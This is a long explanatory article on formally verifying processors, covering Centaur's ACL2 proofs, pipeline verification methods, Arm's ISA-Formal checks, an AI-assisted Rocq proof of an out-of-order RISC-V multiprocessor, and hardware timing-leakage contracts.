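The microcode lemma also needs a fixed sequence of uops, although the registers they use may vary. The tools use another counterexample to find one possible sequence, then check whether the engineer's description allows any others. Suppose the engineer forgot to say that the destination is a register. A memory destination has to be loaded first, which takes different uops. A proof about the register sequence alone would be correct but would miss these cases, with no sign that they were missing. The check for other sequences finds them, and the engineer can write a separate lemma for memory destinations.

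A precondition that no state satisfies is the extreme case of this mistake, because any theorem that assumes it is trivially true. In their microcode work, Davis and colleagues could use a SAT solver to search for a state that meets the precondition.

Because ACL2 models can also run on ordinary numbers, engineers could try a few concrete cases before starting a proof. When a proof failed, they could run the failing case and give the designers a test that reproduced the failure.

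### Arithmetic that needs human help

Most of the roughly 600 uop proofs ran without human help. Nearly all uops take a fixed number of clock cycles, so GL can simulate the hardware for that many cycles and compare the result with the uop's definition. The proofs allow other uops in the pipeline but assume that the scheduler never lets two uops finish in the same cycle, as a four-cycle uop and a three-cycle uop started one cycle later would. About ten percent of the uops and operations needed human help, including square roots, division, and floating-point addition, multiplication and multiply-add.

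A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. To add two of them, the hardware first shifts the digits of the smaller number until the points line up. The shift depends on the difference between the exponents, so a BDD order that pairs up the right bits for one difference won't do so for another. The standard solution is to prove a separate lemma for each difference, with its own order, and then prove that the cases cover every input.

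Multiplication is harder because BDDs for a product grow exponentially with the width of the numbers. A fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c and rounds only once, has both this problem and the shifting problem of addition. Centaur's engineers divided multipliers into sub-units, simulated each one, and proved in ACL2 that the sub-units combine correctly.

Whether a proof needs splitting depends heavily on the width of the numbers. *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola, 2022) describes a method used at Intel to separate the circuitry for 16-bit floating-point numbers from the full-width circuitry around it. With this method, Intel's engineers verified even multiply-add and division for 16-bit numbers without splitting the proof, and they found several bugs early.

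Dividers pose a different problem, since the number of clock cycles depends on the data and there is no fixed run to simulate. The engineer has to find an invariant instead. A very simple divider, for example, could divide 29 by 4 by subtracting 4 again and again while counting the subtractions. If q is the count and r is what remains, then

29 = 4q + r

holds at the start, when q is 0 and r is 29, and each step preserves it because q grows by 1 while r shrinks by 4. When r falls below 4, q must be the quotient, 7, and r the remainder, 1. The argument doesn't depend on how many steps the divider took. Real dividers store their intermediate results in much less obvious forms, and somebody has to understand those forms to state the invariant.

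The effort can still be worthwhile. *Industrial Use (of ACL2) for Hardware Verification* (Hunt, 2021) describes an Oracle circuit that computed quotients and square roots by looking up a first guess in a table and improving it four times. Oracle's tests took more than a month on over a thousand machines and still missed bugs. After an engineer had developed a proof in ACL2, checking a new version took hours. The designers could then experiment daily, and they reduced the table to 60% of its original size and the rounds of improvement from four to three.

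### Loops in microcode

Plain simulation also can't handle loops in microcode. Davis and colleagues give the example of a short routine that fills an area of scratch memory with zeros. One register holds an address and another a count. Each round writes a zero at the address, adds 8 to the address and subtracts 1 from the count, and the routine returns when the count reaches 0. The count is a 64-bit number, so a simulator that unrolled the loop for every possible count would effectively never finish.

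The engineer instead states what the whole loop does. Starting from address a and a positive count k, it clears k entries, leaves the count at 0 and leaves the address at a + 8k. Symbolic simulation or ACL2's own methods can check a single round, once for the last round and once for any earlier one. Induction does the rest. After one round the address is a + 8 and the count is k − 1, so by the statement for k − 1 the final address is

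(a + 8) + 8(k − 1) = a + 8k.

The count falls on every iteration, which shows that the loop ends. The engineer also has to require that all the addresses are valid and that k isn't 0 at the start.

The team used the same technique on a routine of about 800 lines that unpacks compressed data while the processor starts up. The routine has nested loops and many subroutines, and its proof required about 50 statements about blocks and loops. SHRD has no loop, and Goel and colleagues report that GL can automatically prove many instructions without loops correct.

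### A vector instruction

VPSHRDQ performs the same operation as SHRD on eight pairs of 64-bit numbers at once. It belongs to AVX-512, a set of x86 instructions for 512-bit registers. It can also use a mask with one bit for each of the eight results. Where the bit is 0, the processor keeps the old value or writes zero instead of the result, depending on a mode in the instruction.

The uop program has 7 uops, compared with 14 for SHRD. It computes a left-shift count, shifts one source right and the other left, and combines the results, handling the lower and upper 256 bits separately. But each uop does far more work, so the proofs about the EXEC hardware were more involved. The decode proof also had more exceptions to check. For example, an instruction without a mask is not allowed to specify that skipped results become zero. Each decode lemma still took only a few seconds.

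The microcode proof hardly changed. Goel and colleagues treated the shift amount, the mask and the masking mode as variables, so one proof covered every combination that leads to the same uops. The added complexity was mostly in the uop lemmas, which the team had to prove anyway.

### Bugs found and instructions covered

The project soon found bugs that uop proofs alone could not have found. In some cases a uop's source was marked "don't care" although the instruction needed it to be 0. One of the many variants of an AVX-512 instruction ignored its mask, and some AVX-512 instructions failed to raise an exception during decoding. The uops can be correct in all these cases, because the mistakes are in how the processor recognises an instruction or combines its uops. They appear only when someone compares the whole instruction with the ISA.

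When Goel and colleagues published, proofs about DECODE and EXEC were nearly complete, but most instructions still lacked a proof covering the whole path from bytes to result. Complete proofs already existed for much simpler machines. Hunt describes one for the FM9001, a 32-bit processor from around 1990, which shows that the processor's network of logic gates implements its entire instruction set.

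The effort kept growing until Centaur's end. In May 2021 Slobodova and colleagues still listed the scheduling logic and the uops that access memory as future work. Hunt reported that by November the design had reached 1.5 million lines of Verilog, which ACL2 could turn into a model in nine minutes. After each design update, 154 processor cores rechecked thousands of properties. These covered the arithmetic hardware for more than a thousand instructions and parts of the memory system's behavior, such as that nothing can interrupt certain updates halfway. Some proofs needed over 40 gigabytes of memory and 150 hours of processor time. Hunt credits the tools with finding thousands of bugs, including one that Centaur had been shipping for years. That bug had persuaded the company to invest in the method.

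### After Centaur

In the same month, Centaur's owner, VIA, announced that Intel would pay $125 million to recruit some of Centaur's employees (Smith, 2021, *VIA To Offload Parts of x86 Subsidiary Centaur to Intel*). *Centaur Trots Off Into the Sunset* (Gwennap, 2021) reported that the design team had joined Intel, while VIA kept the designs but had no engineers left to support them. The uop specifications were proprietary too, so outsiders can't continue the proofs.

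Centaur's verification engineers later moved to other companies. Slobodova was at Intel in 2023 (Coglio and Swords, 2023). By May 2025 she was at Arm, Goel was at Amazon Web Services and Sumners was at AMD (Gamboa and Manolios, 2025, *Proceedings of the 19th International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover*). Intel had adopted symbolic simulation independently of Centaur's engineers, and Kaivola describes proofs about execution hardware as standard practice there for two decades.

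The tools are public and still in development. Centaur had already built FGL, a successor to GL that can also apply proved rewrite rules during a simulation. *What's New in the Community Books Since the ACL2-2023 Workshop* (Coglio, Jurgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists improvements to FGL and to the SystemVerilog tools. One improvement makes it easier to reason about a circuit one step at a time instead of unrolling it, and a new tutorial covers a divider. ACL2's public x86 model gained new instructions and can now run a modified version of Linux.

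By Ueyama and Shinagawa's count, that model still covers only 1,183 of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual, or 28%. Their own model covers 96%. AI, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, translated the manual with a developer reviewing its work, and most of the work took about four weeks. Writing an ISA model used to be a major project, so this removes one of the obstacles to a proof like Centaur's. However, the new model relies on external C and C++ functions for floating-point arithmetic, so it can't yet serve as the specification for the multiply-add and division proofs, which needed the most human help.

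## Proving that overlapping instructions do not interfere

Centaur's proof of SHRD starts with no other instruction in progress. On a working chip, the next instruction may need RCX before SHRD has stored its result there, and a later instruction may run first because its operands are ready sooner. The control logic still has to give every instruction the right values. It forwards results that the processor hasn't stored yet, makes some instructions wait, and cancels work based on a wrong guess about a branch. Burch and Dill reported in 1994 that many designers found most of their bugs in this logic.

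Methods for verifying that overlapping instructions do not interfere with each other differ in how much of the processor's internals an engineer has to explain, and in whether the result covers every possible execution.

### Flushing the pipeline

Burch and Dill derive their abstraction function, which empties (flushes) the pipeline, from the processor's design. Almost every processor has an input setting that keeps new instructions out, and leaving it on for enough clock cycles flushes the pipeline. Their tool simulates the flush symbolically.

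To keep the formulas small, the tool treats the arithmetic unit as an unknown function f and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose the ISA requires R3 to become f(add, R1, R2). If the design sends the current values of R1 and R2 to the unit and stores the result two ticks later, its expression for R3 matches the ISA's for any f. An old value of R1 from the forwarding logic would make the two expressions differ. One proof therefore covers registers of any width and any set of arithmetic operations, as long as someone verifies the arithmetic separately, as Centaur did with its uop lemmas.

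Burch and Dill applied the method to a five-stage pipeline for part of DLX, a simple instruction set for teaching. The whole check took less than 66 seconds and needed no invariants. When they put a bug into the forwarding logic, the tool produced counterexamples in about 8 seconds.

The user supplies a condition that identifies the ticks on which the pipeline can't accept a new instruction, and the ISA model doesn't move on those ticks. A processor that got stuck and never accepted another instruction would therefore match an ISA model that never moved. Burch and Dill added an automatic check to exclude this case. Manolios and Srinivasan, in *A Complete Compositional Reasoning Framework for the Efficient Verification of Pipelined Machines*, argue that the method can't detect deadlock even with such a check. They require a natural number that decreases whenever the design takes a step and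 the ISA model doesn't. Because this number can't decrease forever, the design must eventually make progress.

### Why the formulas explode

Flushing becomes impractical for larger pipelines because the simulator loses track of where each instruction is. Burch (1996), in *Techniques for Verifying Superscalar Microprocessors*, gives the example of an instruction that may need a value from a load just ahead of it. If it does, it waits for one tick and leaves an empty slot, or bubble, in front of it. Let p be the condition that it has to wait. After one tick of flushing, two of the stages contain

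```
decode:   if p then instruction else bubble
execute:  if p then bubble else instruction
```

On the next tick, these expressions move into the following stages, and eventually they become part of the formula for every register the instruction might change. A single uncertainty of this kind causes little trouble, but a superscalar processor, which can start several instructions in one tick, has many, and each can affect where the other instructions are.

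Burch added a control input that makes the instruction wait for one tick during the flush whether it needs to or not, so its position is always known during simulation. Burch used the modified design only to build the abstraction function, so a mistake in it could make a correct processor fail the check but couldn't make a faulty one pass. Burch also split the commuting diagram into three smaller ones and improved the simplification of formulas. Together, these changes made it possible to verify a DLX model that starts up to two instructions at once.

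Flushing suits short pipelines that drain in a known number of ticks, because the engineer has to describe very little of the design's internals. It works poorly with a divider whose running time depends on the data, since the division isn't guaranteed to finish in any fixed number of ticks.

### One completion function per instruction

An engineer can avoid simulating the flush by describing how finishing each instruction would change the programmer-visible state, without specifying how or when the hardware does this. Hosabettu, Srivas and Gopalakrishnan called such a description a completion function in *Decomposing the Proof of Correctness of Pipelined Microprocessors* (1998).

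Their simplest pipeline has four stages, which fetch, decode, execute and write back. Three sets of internal registers separate the stages, and each set holds one unfinished instruction. Suppose R1 holds 5, R2 holds 7, and the other registers hold 0:

| Instruction, oldest first | Next stage | What the pipeline holds | Completion function |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 = R1 + R2 | Write back | The result 12 and the destination R3 | W: store the result |
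| R4 = R2 − R1 | Execute | The numbers 7 and 5, "subtract", R4 | E: calculate and store |
| R5 = R1 + 1 | Decode | The instruction itself | D: read, calculate and store |

The abstraction function completes the instructions in program order. It computes D(E(W(q))) for a pipeline state q, then removes everything the programmer cannot see. W puts 12 in R3, then E puts 2 in R4, and then D puts 6 in R5.

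Now let the clock tick once. The pipeline stores 12 in R3, moves the other two instructions forward, and fetches a new one, R6 = R2 + 1. Call the new state q′. The proof of the commuting diagram then consists of four lemmas, in which "=" compares only the register contents:

```

R3  R4  R5  R6
Lemma 1:  q′          = W(q)                   12   0   0   0
Lemma 2:  W(q′)       = E(W(q))                12   2   0   0
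Lemma 3:  E(W(q′))    = D(E(W(q)))             12   2   6   0
Lemma 4:  D(E(W(q′))) = step_ISA(D(E(W(q))))   12   2   6   8
```

Lemma 4 is the full correctness condition, and each of the other lemmas helps to prove the next one. In Lemma 2, for example, W now completes the subtraction, which has moved into the last set of internal registers. Lemma 1 already shows that the registers in q′ match those in W(q). So the prover only has to check that the execute stage subtracted the right numbers and kept the right destination, without ever having to expand the formulas for the whole pipeline at once.

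A failed lemma also points to the stage with the mistake. Suppose the third instruction were R5 = R3 + 1. It would read R3 in the same tick that the pipeline stores 12 there. Without forwarding, it would read the old value, 0, and eventually put 1 in R5, while the completion functions give 13. Lemmas 1 and 2 would still hold but Lemma 3 would fail, so the engineer would look for the error in the decode stage. For their DLX pipeline, Hosabettu and colleagues proved a separate lemma about forwarding, which is that the value the decode stage reads equals the one the register file would hold after the three instructions ahead had finished.

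The method also handles stalls and some reordering. An instruction that may have to wait needs one lemma for when it waits and another for when it moves on. In another example, an addition takes one tick to execute and a multiplication takes three, so a later addition can finish first. The processor allows this only if the two instructions write to different registers. Completing them in either order then leaves the same values in the registers, so the proof can put them back in program order. Verifying this example took less than two person-weeks. The two DLX examples had taken about two person-months, including time to learn the theorem prover PVS.

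A large out-of-order processor may have scores of unfinished instructions, too many to write a separate completion function for each. It keeps them in a reorder buffer, which lets instructions execute in any order but makes their results final in program order. In *Proof of Correctness of a Processor with Reorder Buffer* (1999), Hosabettu, Srivas and Gopalakrishnan observed that each instruction in their model's buffer is in one of four states: issued, dispatched to an execution unit, executed, or written back to the buffer. A single completion function of about 15 lines covers all four. Induction over the buffer then replaces the fixed list of lemmas, so the proof works for any number of unfinished instructions. The model had no memory instructions, branches or exceptions.

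Completion functions suit deep pipelines and units with loops, since they don't depend on how long an instruction takes. But writing them requires understanding how each stage stores a half-finished instruction. Tools can derive some of them from the design, though Hosabettu and colleagues warn that this verifies the implementation against itself.

### Arm's end-to-end checks

All of these proofs were about simplified processor models. Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, found that engineers at the chip designer Arm introduced most errors when they turned a microarchitecture into RTL and then optimised it. They also found it hard to hire enough theorem-proving experts. Their method, ISA-Formal, therefore runs on the complete RTL and uses commercial model checkers. It checks a separate property for each class of instruction, covering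 the instruction's path from decoding to retirement (the point at which its result becomes final), rather than dividing the pipeline into stages.

For an addition of registers n and m with destination d, the property is

```
if an ADD retires:  R_after[d] = R_before[n] + R_before[m]
```

The model checker starts with an empty pipeline and checks whether an ADD can give the wrong result after any sequence of instructions up to some length. These earlier instructions can create any combination of stalls and forwarding that fits within that length, so nobody has to guess which combinations might cause an error.

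Reid and colleagues read the registers just before and just after the instruction retires, rather than flushing the pipeline. In a simple pipeline, these values are available at the entrance and exit of the final stage. The hardware usually discards an instruction's opcode soon after decoding, so the verification code moves a copy through the pipeline and holds it whenever the instruction stalls.

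This method found a bug in an Arm processor that could run two instructions side by side. Some Arm instructions take effect only if a condition holds, but the forwarding logic could pick up a value from such an instruction even though its condition had failed. Triggering the bug took five instructions: one to set the condition, one in each of the two pipelines to produce a value that the processor might forward, and one in each to use a forwarded value. The first instruction also had to run in a particular pipeline. The engineers wrote about a dozen properties, and the model checker found the sequence after two minutes. The design had already been through extensive testing and was in its last development phase, when customers evaluate it.

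Arm tried the method on three processors at this late stage and then used it in full on five others, most of them at an earlier stage. It found bugs in all eight. In one out-of-order design it found a bug that occurred when the processor had run out of free internal registers, before the design could even execute loads and stores. The combined results were:

| Area | Share of defects found |
|---|---|
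| Floating-point and vector instructions | 25% |
| Memory instructions | 21% |
| Branches | 21% |
| Integer instructions and basic pipeline control | 18% |
| Exceptions | 8% |
| System instructions | 7% |

Reid explains in *Limitations of ISA-Formal* that the method checks floating-point units on only a few values, such as 0, 1 and infinity. The right answers for these inputs are easy to specify, and a wrong answer still shows that the pipeline delivered the wrong number. Other methods check the arithmetic and the memory system, so the 25% doesn't mean that this method found arithmetic errors in floating-point units.

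Arm generated the properties automatically from its ISA specification, which has 1,280 instruction encodings for its larger processors. For each new processor, engineers mainly had to write code to extract the register values, which took around 2,500 lines for most processors and 4,600 for the most complex one. Out-of-order designs were easier than in-order ones in one respect, because the reorder buffer provides a single place where instructions take effect one after another.

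The method suits a company that is still changing its design, because it produces results within weeks and the checks are useful even while parts of the processor are missing. Engineers can also set the model checker to ignore a known bug until someone has fixed it.

### From a bound to every execution

A successful ISA-Formal check covers only instruction sequences up to the chosen length. If a bug needs forty instructions to appear and the search stops at thirty, the check will miss it. Reid and colleagues note that they would need invariants about the processor to extend the result to sequences of any length.

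The checks also don't guarantee that every instruction retires once and in the right order. Each check takes its starting register values from the processor itself, so if the processor lost an instruction, the next one would start from the wrong values and could still pass. Arm's engineers wrote extra properties to rule this out for some processors.

Ploix and colleagues covered both points for Microsoft's small CHERIoT-Ibex processor. They too checked each instruction from end to end, but they also proved that the processor's state doesn't change between one instruction and the next, so the output of each specification step is the input to the following one. This let them combine the separate checks into a theorem that, over an unlimited run, the processor exchanges exactly the same sequence of reads and writes with memory as the Sail specification.

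Most of their proofs use k-induction. A model checker first shows that a property holds for the first k ticks, then that whenever it has held for k ticks in a row, it also holds on the next. Together, these results show that the property holds at every tick. The second part often fails at first, because the model checker may start from a state that the processor can never reach, such as one in which two stages hold the same instruction. An engineer has to study the failure, think of an invariant that rules out such states, and prove that as well. Ploix and colleagues found almost all of their invariants by hand.

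They also proved that the processor keeps making progress if memory responds within a fixed number of ticks. But the processor has only three pipeline stages, handles instructions in order and, by default, has no branch predictor. They call unbounded proofs a reasonable aim because the core is so small and simple. Arm's bounded checks, by contrast, worked on processors ranging from three-stage microcontrollers to 64-bit out-of-order designs.

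### A chain of intermediate machines

Proving that a complicated processor is correct in all executions can become manageable if the processor differs only slightly from a simpler one that has already been verified. Manolios and Srinivasan built a ten-stage pipeline model from a six-stage one by adding one feature at a time. They compared two ways of verifying each version. The first was to flush the pipeline and compare it directly with the ISA, and the second was to prove that the version refines the previous one.

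| Version | Directly against the ISA | Against the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 stages | 18 s | – |
| 7 stages | 165 s | 0.45 s |
| 8 stages | 791 s | 0.25 s |
| 9 stages | 2,477 s | 0.22 s |
| 10 stages | 6,817 s | 0.30 s |
| Instruction cache added | 8,733 s | 0.09 s |
| Data cache added | Solver failed | 0.16 s |
| Write buffer added | Solver failed | 0.26 s |

Refinement is transitive, so if machine A refines B and B refines C, then A refines C. The short proofs in the last column and the 18-second proof for six stages therefore show that the final machine refines the ISA, and together they take under 20 seconds. The time each proof takes depends mostly on how much the two neighbouring machines differ, and much less on how complicated they are.

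The steps required some extra invariants, such as that every valid cache entry agrees with memory. Defining them took less than a day. Failures were also easier to understand. For a buggy instruction cache, the direct method produced a 4,429-line counterexample, while the step that introduced the cache produced one of 390 lines.

### An out-of-order multiprocessor

In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor...*, Lee and Kang (2026) used a chain like this for several out-of-order cores that share memory. A core is a processor that runs its own stream of instructions. With more than one core, programmers can see the effects of reordering.

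Suppose memory locations x and y both hold 0. One core stores 1 in x and then 1 in y, while another loads y and then x. The second core can get 1 for y and 0 for x, even though no way of interleaving the two programs in order produces this result. This happens if the load of x runs before either store, while the load of y is still waiting for its address, and RISC-V permits it. But if x and y are the same location, the second core would read a new value and then an older one, which RISC-V forbids. The core therefore checks for this case and discards the load that ran too early.

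The specification has to allow the permitted results without describing the hardware that causes them. Lee and Kang use a RISC-V model that executes one instruction at a time, in order, but represents memory as a list of all writes so far. A load may read an older write from the list, but not one older than a write the core has already read or made at that location. A core may also add a write to the list before it reaches the store instruction. This early write is called a promise, and the model allows it only if the core can still execute the matching store.

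The proof has two parts. Here A ⊑ B means that A refines B:

```
One core:
    the core design
      ⊑  Core_OoO    executes out of order, but keeps all
                     instructions in one program-order list
      ⊑  Core_InO    executes one instruction at a time

The whole system:
    many copies of Core_InO, plus memory
      ⊑  TopMod      in-order cores with one shared list of writes
      ⊑  the RISC-V model
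```

The parts of the proof can be combined because refinement still holds when the machines become components of a larger system. If the core design refines Core_InO, a system containing many copies of the design refines the same system with Core_InO in their place. Lee and Kang could therefore reason about out-of-order execution inside a single core without considering the other cores.

Core_OoO leaves out most of the hardware's bookkeeping. The real core spreads information about an instruction over several buffers and has to update them all after a wrong guess about a branch, whereas Core_OoO only cuts off the end of its list. The core design and Core_OoO also handle fences, instructions that restrict memory reordering, differently. This made the two difficult to relate, so the proof uses another machine between them.

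The proof relates Core_OoO to Core_InO by replaying the instructions in order. Core_InO waits while Core_OoO works ahead, then executes each instruction when Core_OoO retires it. The two cores get the same result only if the values the instruction used earlier are still correct when it retires. One invariant guarantees this for registers, and another tracks the source of each loaded value. That source may be an older store still in progress, a store waiting in a buffer, or the core's record of values received from memory. As an older store moves through the core, the source of the value loaded from it moves too.

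The final theorem holds for any number of cores, any buffer sizes, and programs of any length. But it doesn't guarantee progress, so a processor that stopped forever could satisfy it.

### What the AI agents did, and what the proof leaves out

AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and the theorem prover Rocq checked them. Lee and Kang designed the initial specifications, invariants and hardware. They used Claude and Codex agents, with larger models for planning and smaller ones for most of the writing. The agents could change invariants and supporting lemmas freely, because these don't affect the meaning of the final theorem, but they needed approval to change the agreed hardware design or specifications.

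One agent found an error in a specification. To simplify Core_OoO, Lee and Kang had left out the state of a load that the core has selected but not yet sent to memory. The agent produced examples in which this omission made Core_OoO allow behaviour that Core_InO forbids, and it correctly proposed restoring the state.

People still had to help with atomics, instructions that read and change a memory location in one indivisible step. An agent had set up the RISC-V model to add an atomic's write to the memory list when the instruction executed, which always put it after the core's earlier stores. In the hardware, an atomic write can become visible while an earlier store to another address is still waiting in a buffer, so the model was too strict. Lee and Kang suggested letting the core promise the write in advance, and the agent adapted an existing rule to do this.

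Machine checking matters here because arguments about memory ordering are easy to get wrong. Lee and Kang found that the invariants in an earlier published proof about a similar design were too weak, because they allowed a situation in which the hardware could finish a load but the specification had no matching step. The earlier theorem may still be true, but that proof doesn't establish it.

The multiprocessor is simpler than a commercial one. Its memory is an abstract specification without caches. The cores are not superscalar and don't use register renaming, which assigns results to a larger set of internal registers so that instructions wait for each other less often. The processor has no instruction fences and cannot load or store less than a full word.

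Lee and Kang expect the chain to limit the work of adding these features. Someone could prove that a cache system refines the abstract memory, then use it in place of that memory without changing the existing proofs. A superscalar core should still refine Core_OoO, so only the lowest part of the chain would need a new proof. In 2016, Arm's method worked on designs with register renaming and on others that could start two instructions at once, but it checked them only up to a bound.

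## Judging a processor proof: errors in the specification and gaps in coverage

A proof that a processor implements its ISA is only as reliable as the formal ISA it uses. If the formal ISA gives the wrong result for SHRD at some shift amount, the proof would succeed for a chip with the same mistake and fail for a correct chip. The proof also depends on assumptions about the parts of the chip it leaves out, and it can't cover anything the ISA omits, such as how long an instruction takes.

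### Running Arm's manual

Arm's architecture manuals contain tens of thousands of lines of pseudocode, which resembles a program but was meant for human readers. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to turn this pseudocode into a specification that a computer can run. The project covered v8-A, for phones and servers, and v8-M, for microcontrollers. Together their manuals had over 6,000 pages and 1,570 instruction encodings.

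At the start, nobody had run the pseudocode. In *Creating Formal Specifications of Real World Artifacts*, Reid (2017) estimates that about 15% of the specification was missing and recalls doubts about whether running it was possible or even desirable. Correcting syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader. Filling the gaps took more thought. Some places had only a comment where code should have been. The basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing an instruction was described only in English, scattered across the manual, and writing it as code meant settling details such as what happens when the fetch fails.

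Arm then ran the specification on its conformance suite, the programs it uses to check that a processor follows the architecture. The v8-A suite had over 11,000 test programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions. At first the specification couldn't complete a reset, but it eventually passed all the tests of ordinary instructions, 99% of the memory tests and 98% of the tests for switching between 32-bit and 64-bit code. These figures exclude debugging and multiprocessor tests, which make up almost half of the full suite.

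Sometimes a test failed because the test itself was wrong. In one case, the English text and the pseudocode disagreed. The test had followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and someone had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects confirmed that the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator. Reid concluded that the full requirements had been spread across Arm's test suites, simulators and processor designs as well as the official manual.

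### Checking the specification against rules

Tests are not as good at finding behaviour that a specification wrongly permits. Reid explains in a later article, *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, that an executable specification describes what a processor does but not what must never happen. An extension could therefore break a security rule without anybody noticing.

The manual's English text already contained many such rules. One concerns lockup, a state that some Arm processors enter after a serious fault. It lists four ways to leave this state, and Reid took it to mean that there are no others:

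```
lockup ends  →  cold reset, or warm reset,
                or entry to debug state,
                or a higher-priority exception
```

Reid kept the formal rules close to their English wording so that processor designers could review them. An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic and arrays, then searched for a step of the v8-M specification that broke a rule. Translating the specification for the solver turned 15,000 lines into about 500,000.

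With the security extension switched off, the solver proved 36 of the 38 invariants and 21 of the 23 other properties. One property failed, for reasons Reid had not yet worked out, and the other three proofs ran out of time. Each proof assumes that all 38 invariants held before the step, so every other result depends on the two invariants that were not proved. The method still found twelve bugs, two of them security bugs, in a specification that Arm had already tested extensively, and Arm fixed them all (Reid 2017, *Who guards the guards?*).

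### Which instruction sets have an official formal model

Arm now publishes its specification in machine-readable form. RISC-V has an official Sail model, which tools can translate into definitions for the theorem provers Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq. Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, point out that nobody has verified the translation into Rocq, so any proof that uses it depends on the translation being correct. They instead wrote a RISC-V model directly in Rocq and proved 131 lemmas about its instructions, but they still needed the official test suites to catch subtle misreadings of the specification.

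The official x86 specification is still a set of manuals in prose and pseudocode. According to *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026), researchers have built several formal x86 models, but neither Intel nor AMD has adopted one. A proof about an x86 processor therefore depends on someone's interpretation of the manuals.

### What the proof assumes

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves a four-stage RISC-V core correct and lists everything a reader still has to trust. The list includes about 700 lines that define the instructions and what may affect their timing, a definition of what an outsider can observe, and models of the memory and the outside world. It also includes the core of Rocq, which checks the proof, and a 200-line program that prints the verified design as SystemVerilog.

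A reader can put together a similar list for any processor proof:

| Part | What to find out | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memory system | Does the proof cover the caches or assume that memory works? | Lee and Kang and Lau and colleagues assume it |
| Scheduler | Does the proof cover the choice of which operation runs next? | Centaur's proofs leave it out; Lee and Kang cover it |
| Exceptions and interrupts | Can they occur during the run? | They can in the core of Lau and colleagues, but not in Hosabettu and colleagues' reorder-buffer model |
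| Execution bound | Does the result hold for runs of any length? | Arm's checks stop at a limit; Ploix and colleagues' main theorem has none |
| Trusted tools | Which programs could introduce an error that the proof wouldn't reveal? | Centaur trusted its translation from SystemVerilog; Lau and colleagues trust theirs into it |

Testing can partly make up for an unverified tool. After completing their proof, Lee and Kang generated a hardware design from the same source as the Rocq version and ran the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports. The design passed them all.

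An execution bound may be a sensible choice. *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs* (Reid, 2016) argues that engineers should first find as many bugs as they can, because bugs keep interrupting any attempt to prove there are none. Arm used its bounded checks for this first phase.

### Spectre and the missing clock

Like Meltdown, the attack known as Spectre reveals secrets on processors that satisfy their ISA. It exploits the processor's guesses about branches. Reineke illustrates it with a program like this:

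```
if input < size of A:
    y = A[input]
    z = B[y]
```

Suppose A has 16 entries and an attacker sets the input to 1000. The ISA requires the processor to skip both loads. But the processor may guess that the condition holds and start the loads before checking it. It then reads A[1000], which lies outside the array and holds a secret, say 83, and then reads B[83]. When the processor finds that the condition is false, it discards both results, so the registers and memory are as the ISA requires.

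But the cache now contains the part of B around entry 83. Loading from that part again takes a few clock cycles, while loading from main memory can take hundreds. The attacker can time loads to work out which part the processor read. If the cache stores 32-byte blocks, B starts at a block boundary, and each entry of B takes one byte, the secret must be between 64 and 95.

Burch and Dill's commuting diagram can hold for this processor because their abstraction function removes the cache. Adding exact timings to the ISA would close the gap, but every processor would then have to match those timings, so designers could no longer make new ones faster.

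### Contracts about timing

A hardware-software leakage contract instead lists the information that may affect timing. A common version lists branch decisions, the addresses of loads and stores, and the inputs of instructions whose running time varies. Programmers must keep secrets out of everything on the list, and hardware designers must ensure that nothing else affects timing. In the Spectre example, execution under the ISA skips both loads, so nothing on the list depends on the secret, and a processor that leaks it violates the contract.

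The formal condition compares two runs. For any starting states s and t with the same caches and other internal state,

```
if    leaks(ISA run from s)      =  leaks(ISA run from t)
then  timing(design run from s)  =  timing(design run from t)
```

Here `leaks` gives the listed values at each instruction. Reineke's example is a divider that takes one cycle when the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. Suppose the contract lists only the dividend, the number being divided. Two runs that divide 0 by 0 and 0 by 42 then have the same list but take 1 and 32 cycles, so the processor violates the contract. If the contract lists the divisor instead, the processor satisfies it. A program that always divides by 7 can then keep the dividend secret.

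Checking the condition directly requires four machines, two copies of the ISA and two of the design. In *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduced these to two by deriving the ISA's execution from the instructions the design completes. Within seven days, the new method verified all of their secure designs, including some small out-of-order processors, while the four-machine method verified none. The new method assumes that the processor implements its ISA correctly, and they say larger out-of-order designs remain difficult to verify.

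Lau and colleagues removed that assumption by proving correct results and secure timing together. Ordinary refinement wasn't enough, because the ISA lets a processor choose how many instructions to run before handling an interrupt. A design could reveal a secret bit by handling interrupts immediately only when the bit was 1, and it would still refine the ISA. Their specification therefore requires such choices to depend only on public information.

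The proof also showed that the contract omitted a register whose value affects timing. Programs can write to this register, which holds the address where interrupt handling starts. The processor jumps to that address when an interrupt arrives, so the value can change how long execution takes. The proof could be completed only after the register was added to the contract.

They then checked a compiled encryption program, Salsa20, against the contract. Combining the two results gave a theorem that the program's secret data can't affect its cycle-by-cycle timing on this core. The theorem doesn't mention the contract, so a reader doesn't have to trust that the contract is right. However, the core is small and runs one program at a time, and the theorem doesn't cover leaks through power consumption.

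For some open-source processors, tools can derive much of the contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a tool that builds a contract from tests and then uses a model checker to look for leaks the tests missed. People still have to propose the possible leaks that the tool chooses from. A contract derived from one design also covers only that design, so programmers can't rely on it for the next one.

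Commercial processors are further from a proof. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. But Reineke notes that their ISAs still allow timing to vary because of wrong predictions, and that nobody has yet expressed these guarantees precisely as a contract. Outside researchers can't see the designs, so they run programs on pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable and look for differences, which has revealed previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

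### Why an ISA works as a specification

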